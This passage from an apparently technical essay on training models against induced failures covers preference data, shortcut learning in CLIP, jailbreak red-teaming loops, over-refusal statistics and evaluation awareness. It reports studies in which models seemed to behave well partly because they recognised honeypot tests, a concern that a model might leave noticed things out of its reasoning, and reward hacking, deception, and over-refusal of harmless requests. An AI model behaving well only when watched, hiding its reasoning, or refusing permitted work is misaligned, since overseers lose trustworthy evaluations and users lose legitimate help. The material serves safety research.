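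In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label messages as safe, unsafe or borderline, and chose the training method for each example according to this limit. A partly trained version labelled each example three times. Examples it got right every time needed no further work. When it got an example right once or twice, they used its correct and incorrect outputs as preference pairs for DPO. When it never got an example right, they used ordinary fine-tuning on a correct label with written reasoning.

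The fine-tuning raised the average F1 score from 0.860 to 0.864, and DPO then raised it to 0.878. The researchers didn't try swapping the two treatments, so these gains don't show that the division was necessary. Sorting the examples by three samples is also imprecise, because a model that is right 30% of the time on an example will get all three wrong about a third of the time.

The chosen answer can also come from outside the samples, as in the hand surgeon example, where it is the model's reply to the plain question. If the model gets the plain question wrong too, the answer must come from another source, and that may not be enough. When Xiao and colleagues used a 70B model to supply the chosen answers for Tulu's difficult prompts, Tulu scored 34.4% on AlpacaEval in one setting, the same as without them, and 26.1% in another. They suspect that the prompts were beyond what the smaller model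 could learn.

### When negatives go stale

DT-Guard's preference pairs come from the model before its extra fine-tuning, so by the time DPO uses them, the model may no longer make some of the mistakes they contain. Search systems have the same problem on a larger scale. They store an embedding of every passage in an index, which developers search for hard negatives. Each update to the network changes the embeddings it produces, so the index gradually stops showing which passages are hard for the current network.

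*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called ANCE that refreshes the index during training. Refreshing it after every update would be impractical, because encoding the whole collection took about ten hours on one graphics processor, while computing one update took 19 milliseconds. ANCE therefore trains the network with negatives from the latest finished index while a parallel process encodes the collection with a recent copy of the network. This process replaces the index every 10,000 batches, so the negatives are always slightly out of date, but the delay is limited.

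The researchers measured the share of training negatives that were among the 100 passages the network scored highest. The share was zero for random negatives and 15% for negatives from a keyword search. For ANCE, it rose from 63% to 100%. On MS MARCO, ANCE scored 33.0 out of 100 for placing a relevant passage near the top, compared with 31.1 for a mixture of keyword and random negatives and 26.1 for random negatives alone. The methods differ in where they find negatives as well as in how fresh those negatives are, so refreshing them may account for only part of ANCE's gain.

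In retrieval, an easy negative mostly wastes a training step, since its loss and gradient are close to zero. A stale preference pair keeps more of its influence. Suppose that training against the surgeon has raised the probability of "27" from 0.2 to 0.95 and lowered that of "29" from 0.7 to 0.001. With $\beta=0.1$, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.31. Training therefore keeps suppressing an answer that the model now gives once in a thousand times, which risks likelihood displacement. Meanwhile, the training data has no pair for any new mistake.

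### Collecting fresh failures during training

Collecting failures again from the updated model is the equivalent of refreshing the index. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this continuously for models that answer questions about pictures. At each step, the current model answers a question sixteen times, and a language model scores the answers against a reference. Answers whose scores differ enough become a preference pair. If all sixteen are poor, the reference answer is used as the preferred one. An image generator also draws the scene that the wrong answer describes, and a second loss term trains the model to assign the right answer a higher probability with the real picture than with the generated one.

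The researchers isolated the effect of freshness by training LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same loss on pairs sampled before training and on pairs sampled during it. Training on fresh pairs scored at least four points higher on an index that combines five hallucination tests, both with DPO and with OViP's own loss. The complete OViP method scored 9.6 on a version of this index where the untrained model scores zero. Over several passes through the data, scores eventually fell for every method that did not sample continuously. Collecting new answers only once, between two passes, scored 1.3, no better than the 1.7 for ordinary DPO on existing data.

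Counting only hallucinations gives a different ranking. Ordinary DPO reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 51.4% to 26.6%, while OViP reduced it only to 33.2%. But on another test the DPO model mentioned 48.9% of the objects in the pictures, compared with 50.0% before training and 51.1% with OViP. Training on fixed data had made the model more cautious, and the index counts omissions as well as hallucinations.

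OViP generates new answers and pictures, but the questions and original photographs stay the same. In the surgeon example, this kind of sampling would keep finding new ways the model gives in to the surgeon, but would never introduce the colleagues or the student.

### Why a falling yield is ambiguous

Some developers also refresh the prompts, by running the inducer again on each new version of the model. The share of attempts that produce a failure, or yield, may then fall from round to round. It can be written in terms of failure modes:

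$$Y=\sum_m q_m f_m$$

Here $q_m$ is the share of the inducer's attempts that fall in mode $m$, and $f_m$ is how often those attempts succeed. The yield falls if the model improves in the modes that the inducer reaches. It also falls if the inducer gets worse at provoking failures, for example by repeating itself. Modes with $q_m=0$ have no effect on the yield, however common they are in ordinary use.

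In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model write harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from fixed lists. Whenever a combination succeeded, the program chose its parts more often, which shifted the shares $q_m$ towards modes where the target model was already failing. The researchers kept these increases moderate to avoid narrowing the search too far. If the yield of such a procedure fell after training, that would be good evidence of improvement on requests built from its lists, but requests using a tactic missing from the lists could work as well as before.

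The yield also depends on what counts as a failure. *CHASE* (2026) describes three rounds in which an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful the resulting answers would be for causing harm, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. The defence therefore appears to get worse by the first measure and better by the second. On five attack methods kept out of training, the defender's average harm score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 and then 0.115. This is better evidence of improvement than either of the attacker's figures, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

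Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, paid crowd workers to write sentences that would fool a model whose task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Over 20 rounds, one group faced a model that the researchers retrained after each round, another faced a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without a model. The workers' success rate fell against the retrained model and stayed roughly constant against the fixed one, so fatigue or carelessness is unlikely to explain the fall. The fixed model is an imperfect control, because workers facing it could keep using a trick that had already worked, while those facing the retrained model had to find new ones.

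The researchers and five colleagues therefore also wrote an independent test of about 1,000 examples on the same ten paragraphs, without trying to fool any model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written to fool the changing model made 26% fewer errors on this test than the model trained on sentences written without a model to fool. The ordinary sentences had been the better training data during the first four rounds, so a study that stopped then would have reached the opposite conclusion. The fix was broader than the tricks the workers had used, but it did not extend to other texts. On two existing datasets, none of the three kinds of data improved on the starting model.

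To help find out why the yield is falling, a developer can run the latest inducer on a saved copy of the original model. Suppose the yield was 30% in the first round and is 5% in the fourth. If the fourth-round inducer still succeeds about 30% of the time against the original model, the trained model has changed. If it succeeds only 6% of the time against the original model too, the inducer has weakened, and the fall is little evidence that the model has changed. Running a different inducer on both models then shows whether other failures have also become rarer.

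| Latest inducer on the original model | Different inducer on the trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still succeeds | Succeeds less than on the original | Failures are rarer in more than one kind of situation |
| Still succeeds | Succeeds as often as on the original | The model has improved only where the first inducer looks |
| Rarely succeeds | Succeeds less than on the original | The model has improved, and the first inducer has also weakened |
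| Rarely succeeds | Succeeds as often as on the original | The first inducer is exhausted |

Retesting a model on stored failures shows whether later training has undone earlier repairs. *RvB* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which four successive versions of a safety filter each faced the attacks from all four rounds. Later versions did better even on the oldest attacks, so the later training had not undone the earlier repairs. However, the test could not uncover new weaknesses, because it used a fixed set of old attacks.

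*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a loop that collects new failures from each version of the model, including any that the previous update introduced, and lets developers add new attack methods as they appear. This keeps the examples current and makes the search less likely to stop finding failures. But adding methods makes it hard to compare how many failures each round finds, because a rise may only mean that a new method is better at finding them. To compare rounds, the developer has to run each new method on the earlier versions of the model too.

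## When the model learns to recognise the inducer

An inducer usually leaves a trace in the training data. Every training prompt in the surgeon example contains a claim of expertise, and every rejected solution in RISE contains an edit. If the trace always appears with the same correct response, the model can lower its loss by learning to detect the trace, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. When the trace is in the prompt, the model can learn to behave well only when it recognises the set-up. It can also learn to avoid text that looks altered if the trace is in the rejected answers. Erfanian and colleagues feared that invented names beginning with "Fake" would have this second effect.

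To see how far this could mislead a developer, suppose that training gives the model a detector that responds to a share $d$ of inputs, and that failures become rarer by a share $r$ whenever it responds. If the detector responds equally often whether or not the model was about to fail, the failure rate changes from $F$ to

$$F'=F\,(1-d\,r)$$

Let $r=0.9$. In the surgeon test, the model fails 70% of the time before training. If the detector responds to 95% of the prompts, the failure rate drops to about 10%. On ordinary inputs, the natural failure rate is 12%, and if the detector responds to 5% of them, the rate drops only to about 11.5%. The model can easily learn such a detector because the trace is the same in every pair while the facts differ.

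### Captions with swapped words

The best-documented example comes from models that match pictures with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns a picture and a caption into embeddings and scores the match by how similar the embeddings are. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, found that CLIP was poor at telling "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Given two captions, where guessing would score 50%, it chose the right one 63% of the time when they differed in who did what and 62% when they differed in which object had which property.

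Their explanation is that contrastive training seldom requires attention to word order. A random batch rarely contains two captions with the same words, so a model can find the right caption by checking which words fit the picture. When they shuffled the words of every caption in a standard retrieval test, most models lost little accuracy.

They therefore trained CLIP on hard negatives and called the result NegCLIP. They used a program to swap nouns, adjectives or phrases within each caption, then added the altered caption to the batch as a wrong answer. They also added pictures similar to those already in each batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on properties. In a third test, the model had to pick a photograph's original caption over four scrambled versions, and accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. Performance on ordinary classification and retrieval hardly changed.

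### A trace shared by training and test

Rules for swapping words tend to produce odd captions, such as one in which grass eats a horse, that a reader can reject without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this mattered by giving the captions to two models that cannot see pictures, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks.

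The researchers built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, to remove the trace. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible false captions, and people discarded any that were still true of the picture. The researchers then dropped surplus examples so that each one in which the text-only models gave the true caption a higher score was matched by one in which they gave the false caption a higher score by about the same margin. The text-only models chose the true caption about 50% of the time on the resulting benchmark.

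The table compares versions of CLIP that the researchers trained on the same photographs, with and without false captions. The "rule-made" tests use the older kind of false caption.

| Training captions | Swaps, rule-made | Swaps, SugarCrepe | Replacements, rule-made | Replacements, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | 68.8% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| Plus swapped words | 94.5% | 76.2% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
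| Plus replaced words | 90.0% | 74.9% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| (People) | 100% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% |

Training on swapped words closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score on rule-made swaps, but only 18% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The model trained only on correct captions scored slightly better on SugarCrepe than on the rule-made swaps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

The model trained on replaced words had no swaps in its training data, yet its accuracy on rule-made swaps was 21 points higher than that of the model trained only on correct captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps the advantage was 4 points, so most of the apparent transfer probably came from the oddness that both kinds of rule-made caption share. A developer who tested only on rule-made swaps might mistake the gain for a broad fix. To expose this shortcut, a held-out inducer must produce captions without the same oddness.

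When induced failures carry a very obvious trace, training on them may improve almost nothing beyond those cases. Hsieh and colleagues also trained a model on captions made false by adding "no" or "not". It scored 99.5% on new captions of that kind, up from 61.2%, but did no better on swaps of either sort than the model trained only on correct captions.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

In all these tests, every altered caption is false, so a model that rejects anything altered will pass. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added hard positives, which are altered captions that are still correct. For a picture captioned "cutting board next to pan", the false version has "far from" and the hard positive has "near". For "the crouched cat and the open door", the false version is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the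 hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". The test has 27,443 replacements, like the first example, and 28,748 swaps, like the second.

They measured whether the original caption scored higher than the false one, and then whether both correct captions did. They also counted how often the false caption fell between the two correct ones, which they call brittleness. These are the results for replacements:

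| Model | Original beats false caption | Both correct captions beat it | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Kamath and colleagues, with hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| (People) | 97% | 97% | 0% |

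SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP that other researchers trained on captions with replaced words. DAC-LLM is 26 points better than CLIP by the first measure and 2 points better by the second. On average, DAC-LLM scored correct rewordings (0.131) slightly below false captions (0.134), and it scored the original captions at 0.160.

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut. Every alteration the model saw in training made the caption wrong, so it only had to learn "perturbation detection", which means giving a low score to any caption that looked altered. They also argue that this oversensitivity spreads from one kind of alteration to another, but their figures support that only weakly. Models trained on replacements had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, but models trained on swaps were less brittle than CLIP on replacements.

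### Adding correct alterations to the training data

If the model fails because altered captions in its training are always wrong, training should include some altered captions that are still correct. Kamath and colleagues had a language model write one of these "hard positives" for each of 591,753 captions, and trained CLIP on them together with hard negatives. As the last two model rows of the table show, brittleness on replacements fell from 21.0% to 16.9%, and the share of cases in which both correct captions beat the wrong one rose from 55.7% to 58.0%. On swaps, that share rose only from 60.5% to 61.1%. These gains are small given that people scored 97% on replacements and 100% on swaps.

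It was also specific to the kind of alteration. A model trained on both positives and negatives, but only for replacements, had a brittleness of 26.5% on swaps, compared with 21.2% for a model trained the same way on swaps. A model trained on hard positives alone made the opposite mistake. It learned that alterations never matter and became worse than CLIP at rejecting false replacements.

The positives must also contain the trace. Another version of SVLC had ordinary paraphrases of the captions in its training data, usually worded quite differently from the originals. With these paraphrases, the share of cases in which both correct captions won barely changed on replacements, from 44.5% to 45.0%, but fell on swaps from 61.6% to 45.4%.

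*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) got further than earlier work. Its method, CLIC, places two unrelated photographs side by side and makes a false caption by swapping one word between their captions. Each double picture also has four correct captions, two of which contain the same sentences in a different order, and training contrasts all four with the same false caption. CLIC was tested on SugarCrepe++, a benchmark in which the model must score two differently worded correct captions above a false one. Adding just the false caption improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Adding the extra correct captions, with a loss term that pulled the two reordered ones together, improved SugarCrepe++ as well. The best version raised CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe++ from 69.5% to 76.0% on replacements and from 45.7% to 61.5%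 on swaps. DAC-LLM scored 53.7% and 32.2%, well below the original CLIP.

But the text half of CLIC had not learned which captions mean the same thing. When the benchmark compared captions with each other, without the picture, that version scored slightly below CLIP. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) point to this weakness and train without altered captions, so the model has no alterations to detect during training. Instead, it learns to match short phrases from the original caption, such as "a red couch", with the relevant part of the picture. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this raised SugarCrepe++ accuracy by 6.2 points on replacements and 5.4 on swaps, and accuracy on the comparisons without pictures by more than 7 points each. Accuracy at naming the main object in a photograph fell from 75.9% to 73.5%.

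Hard negatives can also teach the intended skill. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three chat models that accept images on 1,996 multiple-choice questions, each with two hard negatives. On spatial questions from another benchmark, accuracy rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 6.0 for Idefics2 and 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT. Some relation words had appeared in training only as wrong options. If LLaVA-NeXT had only learned to avoid those words, it should have done badly on questions where they were correct, but about two thirds of its gain remained.

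The gain didn't extend far beyond that format. It was about 3 points at most on true-or-false statements about pictures, and LLaVA-1.5 became too inclined to answer "true" after training on other types of question. The training questions also had an old flaw, which is that models could often answer them without seeing the picture. On 500 new questions about how parts relate to wholes, made in the same way, six models scored between 66% and 95% with a plain grey picture in place of the real one. A model can usually rule out an implausible option, such as one in which the pants are wearing the man, from the text alone.

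### Over-refusal

Safety training for language models can have the same structure. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal, marked as chosen, and a compliant reply, marked as rejected. In such data, the chosen answer is nearly always a refusal when a request contains a word like "kill" or uses certain framings, such as asking for instructions as part of a story. A model can lower its loss by refusing whenever these features appear, and it may then decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. That request corresponds to a hard positive because it shares surface features with the harmful requests but should be answered.

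A test made up only of harmful requests cannot detect this. Suppose the model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and one ordinary request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 98 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. These mistakes barely affect the training loss if nearly all the training prompts are harmful.

A model may also over-refuse because it has become more cautious about everything. To tell the two causes apart, a developer can compare how often it refuses harmless requests that share wording with the training prompts and harmless requests that don't. A model that detects the wording will refuse mostly the first kind, while a generally cautious one will refuse both.

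### Recognising a test

The trace can be a whole scenario. Developers test for serious misconduct with honeypots, staged situations that give the model a chance to do something harmful, such as blackmail. If they also train the model to behave well in honeypots, it might learn to behave well or just to recognise honeypots. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

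Anthropic discussed this in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary written on the day of release, quotes the main passages. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on "prompts that resemble 'honeypot' environments". For Opus 4.5, it dropped these prompts and removed parts of the training process that had "accidentally encouraged this kind of reasoning". It instead trained the model on chats in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution.

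Opus 4.5 still remarked that it was in a test about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic could not fully determine why, but suggested that part of the cause was training Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' prompts. If that is right, a model can become aware of tests without training on honeypots. The honeypots may still have caused the awareness in Sonnet 4.5, since the two models also differ in size and other training, and comparing them cannot isolate the honeypots' effect.

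A second experiment fits the shortcut explanation better. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness by altering the models' internal activations, much as Kumar and Chopra did with deference to sources. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more often in tests, while Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less but behaved about the same. One would expect this if Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. The commentary's author similarly guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested to remind it to behave.

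The evidence is indirect, though. Anthropic altered only one layer of each model, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so some awareness may have survived. According to a reply to the commentary, the alteration might also have changed other traits, such as the model's readiness to say controversial things. The author advises against training on artificial honeypots if the tests also use them. Following this advice would avoid the kind of overlap that inflated NegCLIP's results.

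### Matched pairs

The two cases in a matched pair share the trace but have different right answers. The surgeon whose count of 29 includes two sesamoids would provide one such pair. A developer can make more pairs by finding questions that the model gets wrong when asked plainly and having the surgeon give the right answer.

| The surgeon's claim | Model's plain answer | Chosen | Rejected | Result of never yielding to an expert |
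|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand has 29 bones | 27 | 27 | 29 | Right |
| The wrist has 8 bones | 7 | 8 | 7 | Wrong |

With equal numbers of each kind, the shortcut no longer lowers the loss. Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of keeping the first answer. A rule that depends only on the claim of expertise changes these odds equally for both kinds of surgeon, so the average DPO loss is

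$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)\big]\;\ge\;\log 2$$

The minimum, about 0.69, is the loss before training. If the model becomes about ten times as likely to keep its answer relative to yielding, with $\beta=0.1$, the loss for the mistaken surgeon falls to 0.58 as before. The loss for the correct surgeon rises to 0.82, so the average is 0.70, slightly worse than at the start. The model can improve on 0.69 only by using something other than the claim of expertise. It could still do so by memorising the facts in the training pairs, so the developer has to check the result on fresh questions.

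The proportions matter, because the shortcut works again if three quarters of the surgeons are mistaken. The loss is then lowest when the odds of keeping the first answer have risen by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$, which is about 59,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Training would normally stop far short of that, but it would push the model towards ignoring experts until it stopped.

The model also needs some way to tell which surgeon is right. If it has no idea how many bones the wrist has, and the surgeon gives only a number, the correct and mistaken claims look alike. A pair is therefore useful when the model partly knows the answer, or when the surgeon gives a reason that the model can check. Reasons can also become a trace. If only the correct surgeons give them, the model can learn to accept any claim that comes with a reason, so some of the mistaken surgeons should give bad reasons.

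A developer can look for leftover traces as Hsieh and colleagues did, by testing whether a model can pick the chosen answer without seeing the question. If it can, the answers contain a clue unrelated to being right, and the developer can drop pairs until the clue is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. This removes only clues somebody has thought to measure. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on generalisation, recommends also varying the features that shouldn't matter. It cites a 2016 project in which varying the wall colours, lighting and furniture in a simulator helped a flying robot cope with real rooms. In the surgeon example, the developer would vary the profession, the wording and the length of the conversation. Variation makes any single trace less reliable, but the training set still needs cases where the expert is correct.

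Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that developers will need matched pairs for each kind of trace, since learning to accept correct replacements did not help with swaps. For honeypots, the matching case looks like an opportunity for misconduct, but the suspicious action is legitimate, such as opening a confidential file that the task requires. The commentary on Opus 4.5 instead proposes training the model on openly hypothetical scenarios, then training it to act the same way in realistic ones. A reply warns that the model could learn to leave what it has noticed out of its written reasoning, and suggests rewarding only the final action to remove the incentive.

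## Whether gains carry over to failures found by other means

Varied wording and matched pairs make a model less likely to learn to recognise the inducer, but they do not guarantee that the fix extends to failures induced by other methods. Testing this requires a held-out inducer, one not used to produce the training data. Some studies used one deliberately. Others used benchmarks that happen to provoke errors differently from the training data, so their results can be sorted afterwards by how the errors were induced.

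### A shared signal behind different prompts

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied hallucinations on questions that a model can answer. They asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trivia questions and kept the questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked these again after one of four kinds of text: an instruction to be truthful, a request in a persona's voice, a story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test, or ordinary instructions for an assistant. The models got 4% to 14% of the questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

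The four kinds of text caused largely different errors. Of the questions that a model missed under at least one of any two kinds, it missed only 29% to 47% under both. If each kind caused 100 errors, any two would share 45 to 64 of them.

Simhi and colleagues also trained detectors, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations at the end of an answer to label it correct or hallucinated. A detector trained on one kind of text did less than 5% worse on the other three kinds than detectors trained on them. The errors therefore look alike inside the model even when the questions differ. If one internal state leads to all of them, training that corrects it under one prompt could correct it under the others.

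That makes transfer plausible, but a detector only reads the activations, so the pattern it finds may accompany errors without causing them. Even if the pattern does cause errors, DPO can lower its loss by changing other weights, such as those that respond to the story about the student.

In a second experiment, which came closer to testing the cause, the researchers shifted the activations towards their average for correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the hallucinations on questions the model could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had always got wrong. Missing knowledge therefore seems to be a separate failure mode, which training on the first kind of error would probably not fix. The researchers computed and tested each shift with the same kind of text, so this experiment does not show transfer either.

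### An early test in which hallucination increased

In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) trained models on an artificial failure and measured the effect on practical tasks. They gave a model a list of random names and asked for the first few that began with a certain letter. Two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna, kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time. The task suits training because a program can check every answer.

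The researchers trained on the correct answers, without preference pairs. In some runs they trained all the model's weights, and in others they trained only a short addition to the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Some runs also included reference prompts, unrelated questions on which the training penalised any change in the model's output. All the versions hallucinated less on the names task. The table shows how often they hallucinated, on average, when answering questions from search results, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports.

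| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| All weights, names task only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| All weights, with reference prompts | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, names task only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, with reference prompts | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Training all of Vicuna's weights on the names task fixed the induced failure but made the practical one much more common. Jones and colleagues suggest that the models learned accidental features of the task. For example, correct lists of names never contained a line break, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks and then stop after writing "The items are:". The reference prompts counteract this because good answers to them contain line breaks.

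Some of the improvements also came from saying less. In clinical reports, Vicuna's best version included 15% fewer details supported by the conversation. Orca's best version included 19% fewer unsupported details and only 1% fewer supported ones, which is better evidence of a real improvement. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over, but the experiment shows that training on an induced failure can raise the failure rate elsewhere.

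### Which picture tests use a held-out inducer

The table groups the tests of HII-DPO and HalluVL-DPO by how each test brings out errors. HII-DPO was trained on masked photographs, and HalluVL-DPO was trained mainly on true and false premises and on descriptions. All results are for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Method | Test | Relation to the training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HII-DPO | Describing new masked photographs | Same inducer | Missing object named: 68.6% to 18.8% |
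| HII-DPO | Yes/no questions about masked photographs | Same inducer, new kind of question | Wrong "yes": 52.2% to 28.1% |
| HII-DPO | Describing ordinary photographs | No inducer | Descriptions with a hallucinated object: 52.7% to 4.0% |
| HII-DPO | HallusionBench | Held-out inducer | Accuracy: 46.9% to 47.7% |
| HalluVL-DPO | False premises, in two benchmarks | Same inducer | Premises rejected: 5.9% to 83.5% and 0.5% to 71.2% |
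| HalluVL-DPO | Describing ordinary photographs | No inducer | Descriptions with a hallucinated object: 53.0% to 12.0% |
| HalluVL-DPO | HallusionBench | Held-out inducer | Total of three accuracies: 81.4 to 82.0 out of 300 |

Only HallusionBench, which uses ambiguous and conflicting cues, counts as a held-out way of inducing failures, and neither method changed results on it much. Both methods reduced errors on ordinary photographs, which is the other requirement for a broad fix. But the task was not new, because both methods' training included requests to describe a picture in detail.

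Choosing pictures that provoke the model also added little on ordinary photographs and helped more on masked ones, which resembled the chosen pictures. For comparison, Yang and colleagues masked objects at random, without checking whether the model still mentioned them. Random masking reduced hallucinated descriptions of ordinary photographs to 9.3%, which is 89% of the full method's improvement. On masked photographs, it achieved 63% of the improvement.

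SENTINEL offers a better test of transfer because it trains without masked photographs. When models trained this way described masked photographs, the share of descriptions that named the missing object still fell by more than two fifths. But Khayatan and colleagues found that SENTINEL did not help models reject false premises in questions. LLaVA-v1.5-7B rejected 5.9% of them before this training and 4.8% after, and Qwen2-VL-7B rejected about 58% both times.

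A single inducer can expose more than one failure. When an object was masked, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B named it in 59.0% of descriptions, but wrongly answered "yes" only 4.1% of the time when asked whether it was there. HII-DPO cut the rate of naming the object to 15.5%, while the rate of wrong answers rose slightly to 4.7%. The rate of wrong answers had little room to improve, so this is not a failed transfer. The gap between the two rates suggests that the model usually recognised the object's absence and went wrong while writing the description.

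Khayatan and colleagues also tried training one model on another's failures. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 58% of false premises before training, 72% after training on pairs made by LLaVA, and 80% to 83% after training on its own. Training on the model's own failures helped more, but much of the benefit did not depend on them.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a wider test, carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to mitigate ten kinds of failure in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training and could not use benchmark questions or text from a stronger model.

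Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the headroom closed, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training removes:

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}$$

Here $s_b^0$ is the untrained model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_b$ is its score after training, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect score closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero.

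For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The table gives the best combined score they report for each failure and what the hidden benchmark contained.

| Failure | Headroom closed on scored benchmarks | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Adventure games that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
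| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Hidden instructions met while using software tools |
| Compliance with jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of a scored benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a scored benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
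| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If training had no effect on unseen tests and each result were a coin toss, ten improvements would happen about once in a thousand attempts. But the hidden benchmarks for power seeking and privacy are new portions of benchmarks that the agents were already optimising, so they are closer to fresh questions than to a held-out way of inducing the failure. The benchmarks for prompt injection, jailbreaks and sycophancy provoke the failure in a different way, so gains on them are stronger evidence of a broad fix.

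The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to make another misbehave. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge rated the worst behaviour in each from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The researchers had already used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, but the audit played no part in selection in these runs and its scenarios were new, so it was a true held-out inducer. Because it still tries to provoke a known failure, it cannot show how often that failure occurs naturally.

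For two failures, the researchers also audited lower-ranked methods. The rankings covered methods with a combined score above zero. Lower ratings are safer.

| | Untrained | Bottom method | 10th percentile | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods did almost no better in the audit than those in the middle of the rankings. One explanation is that their extra gains were specific to the scored benchmarks. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because four methods for each of two failures are too few. The lowest-ranked deception method had improved the model's results on every scored benchmark, but in the audit the model behaved worse than it had without training.

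The best benchmark scores were similar for the two failures, 82% for deception and 79% for prompt injection, so the scores alone would not have predicted the difference in the audit. There, the top method moved deception only about 28% of the way to the safest rating, and prompt injection about 86%.

The reported methods also lowered scores on IFEval, a test of the general ability to follow explicit instructions, for all ten failures. In five cases the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the study's ability check because it used too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

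### What happens when only one benchmark counts

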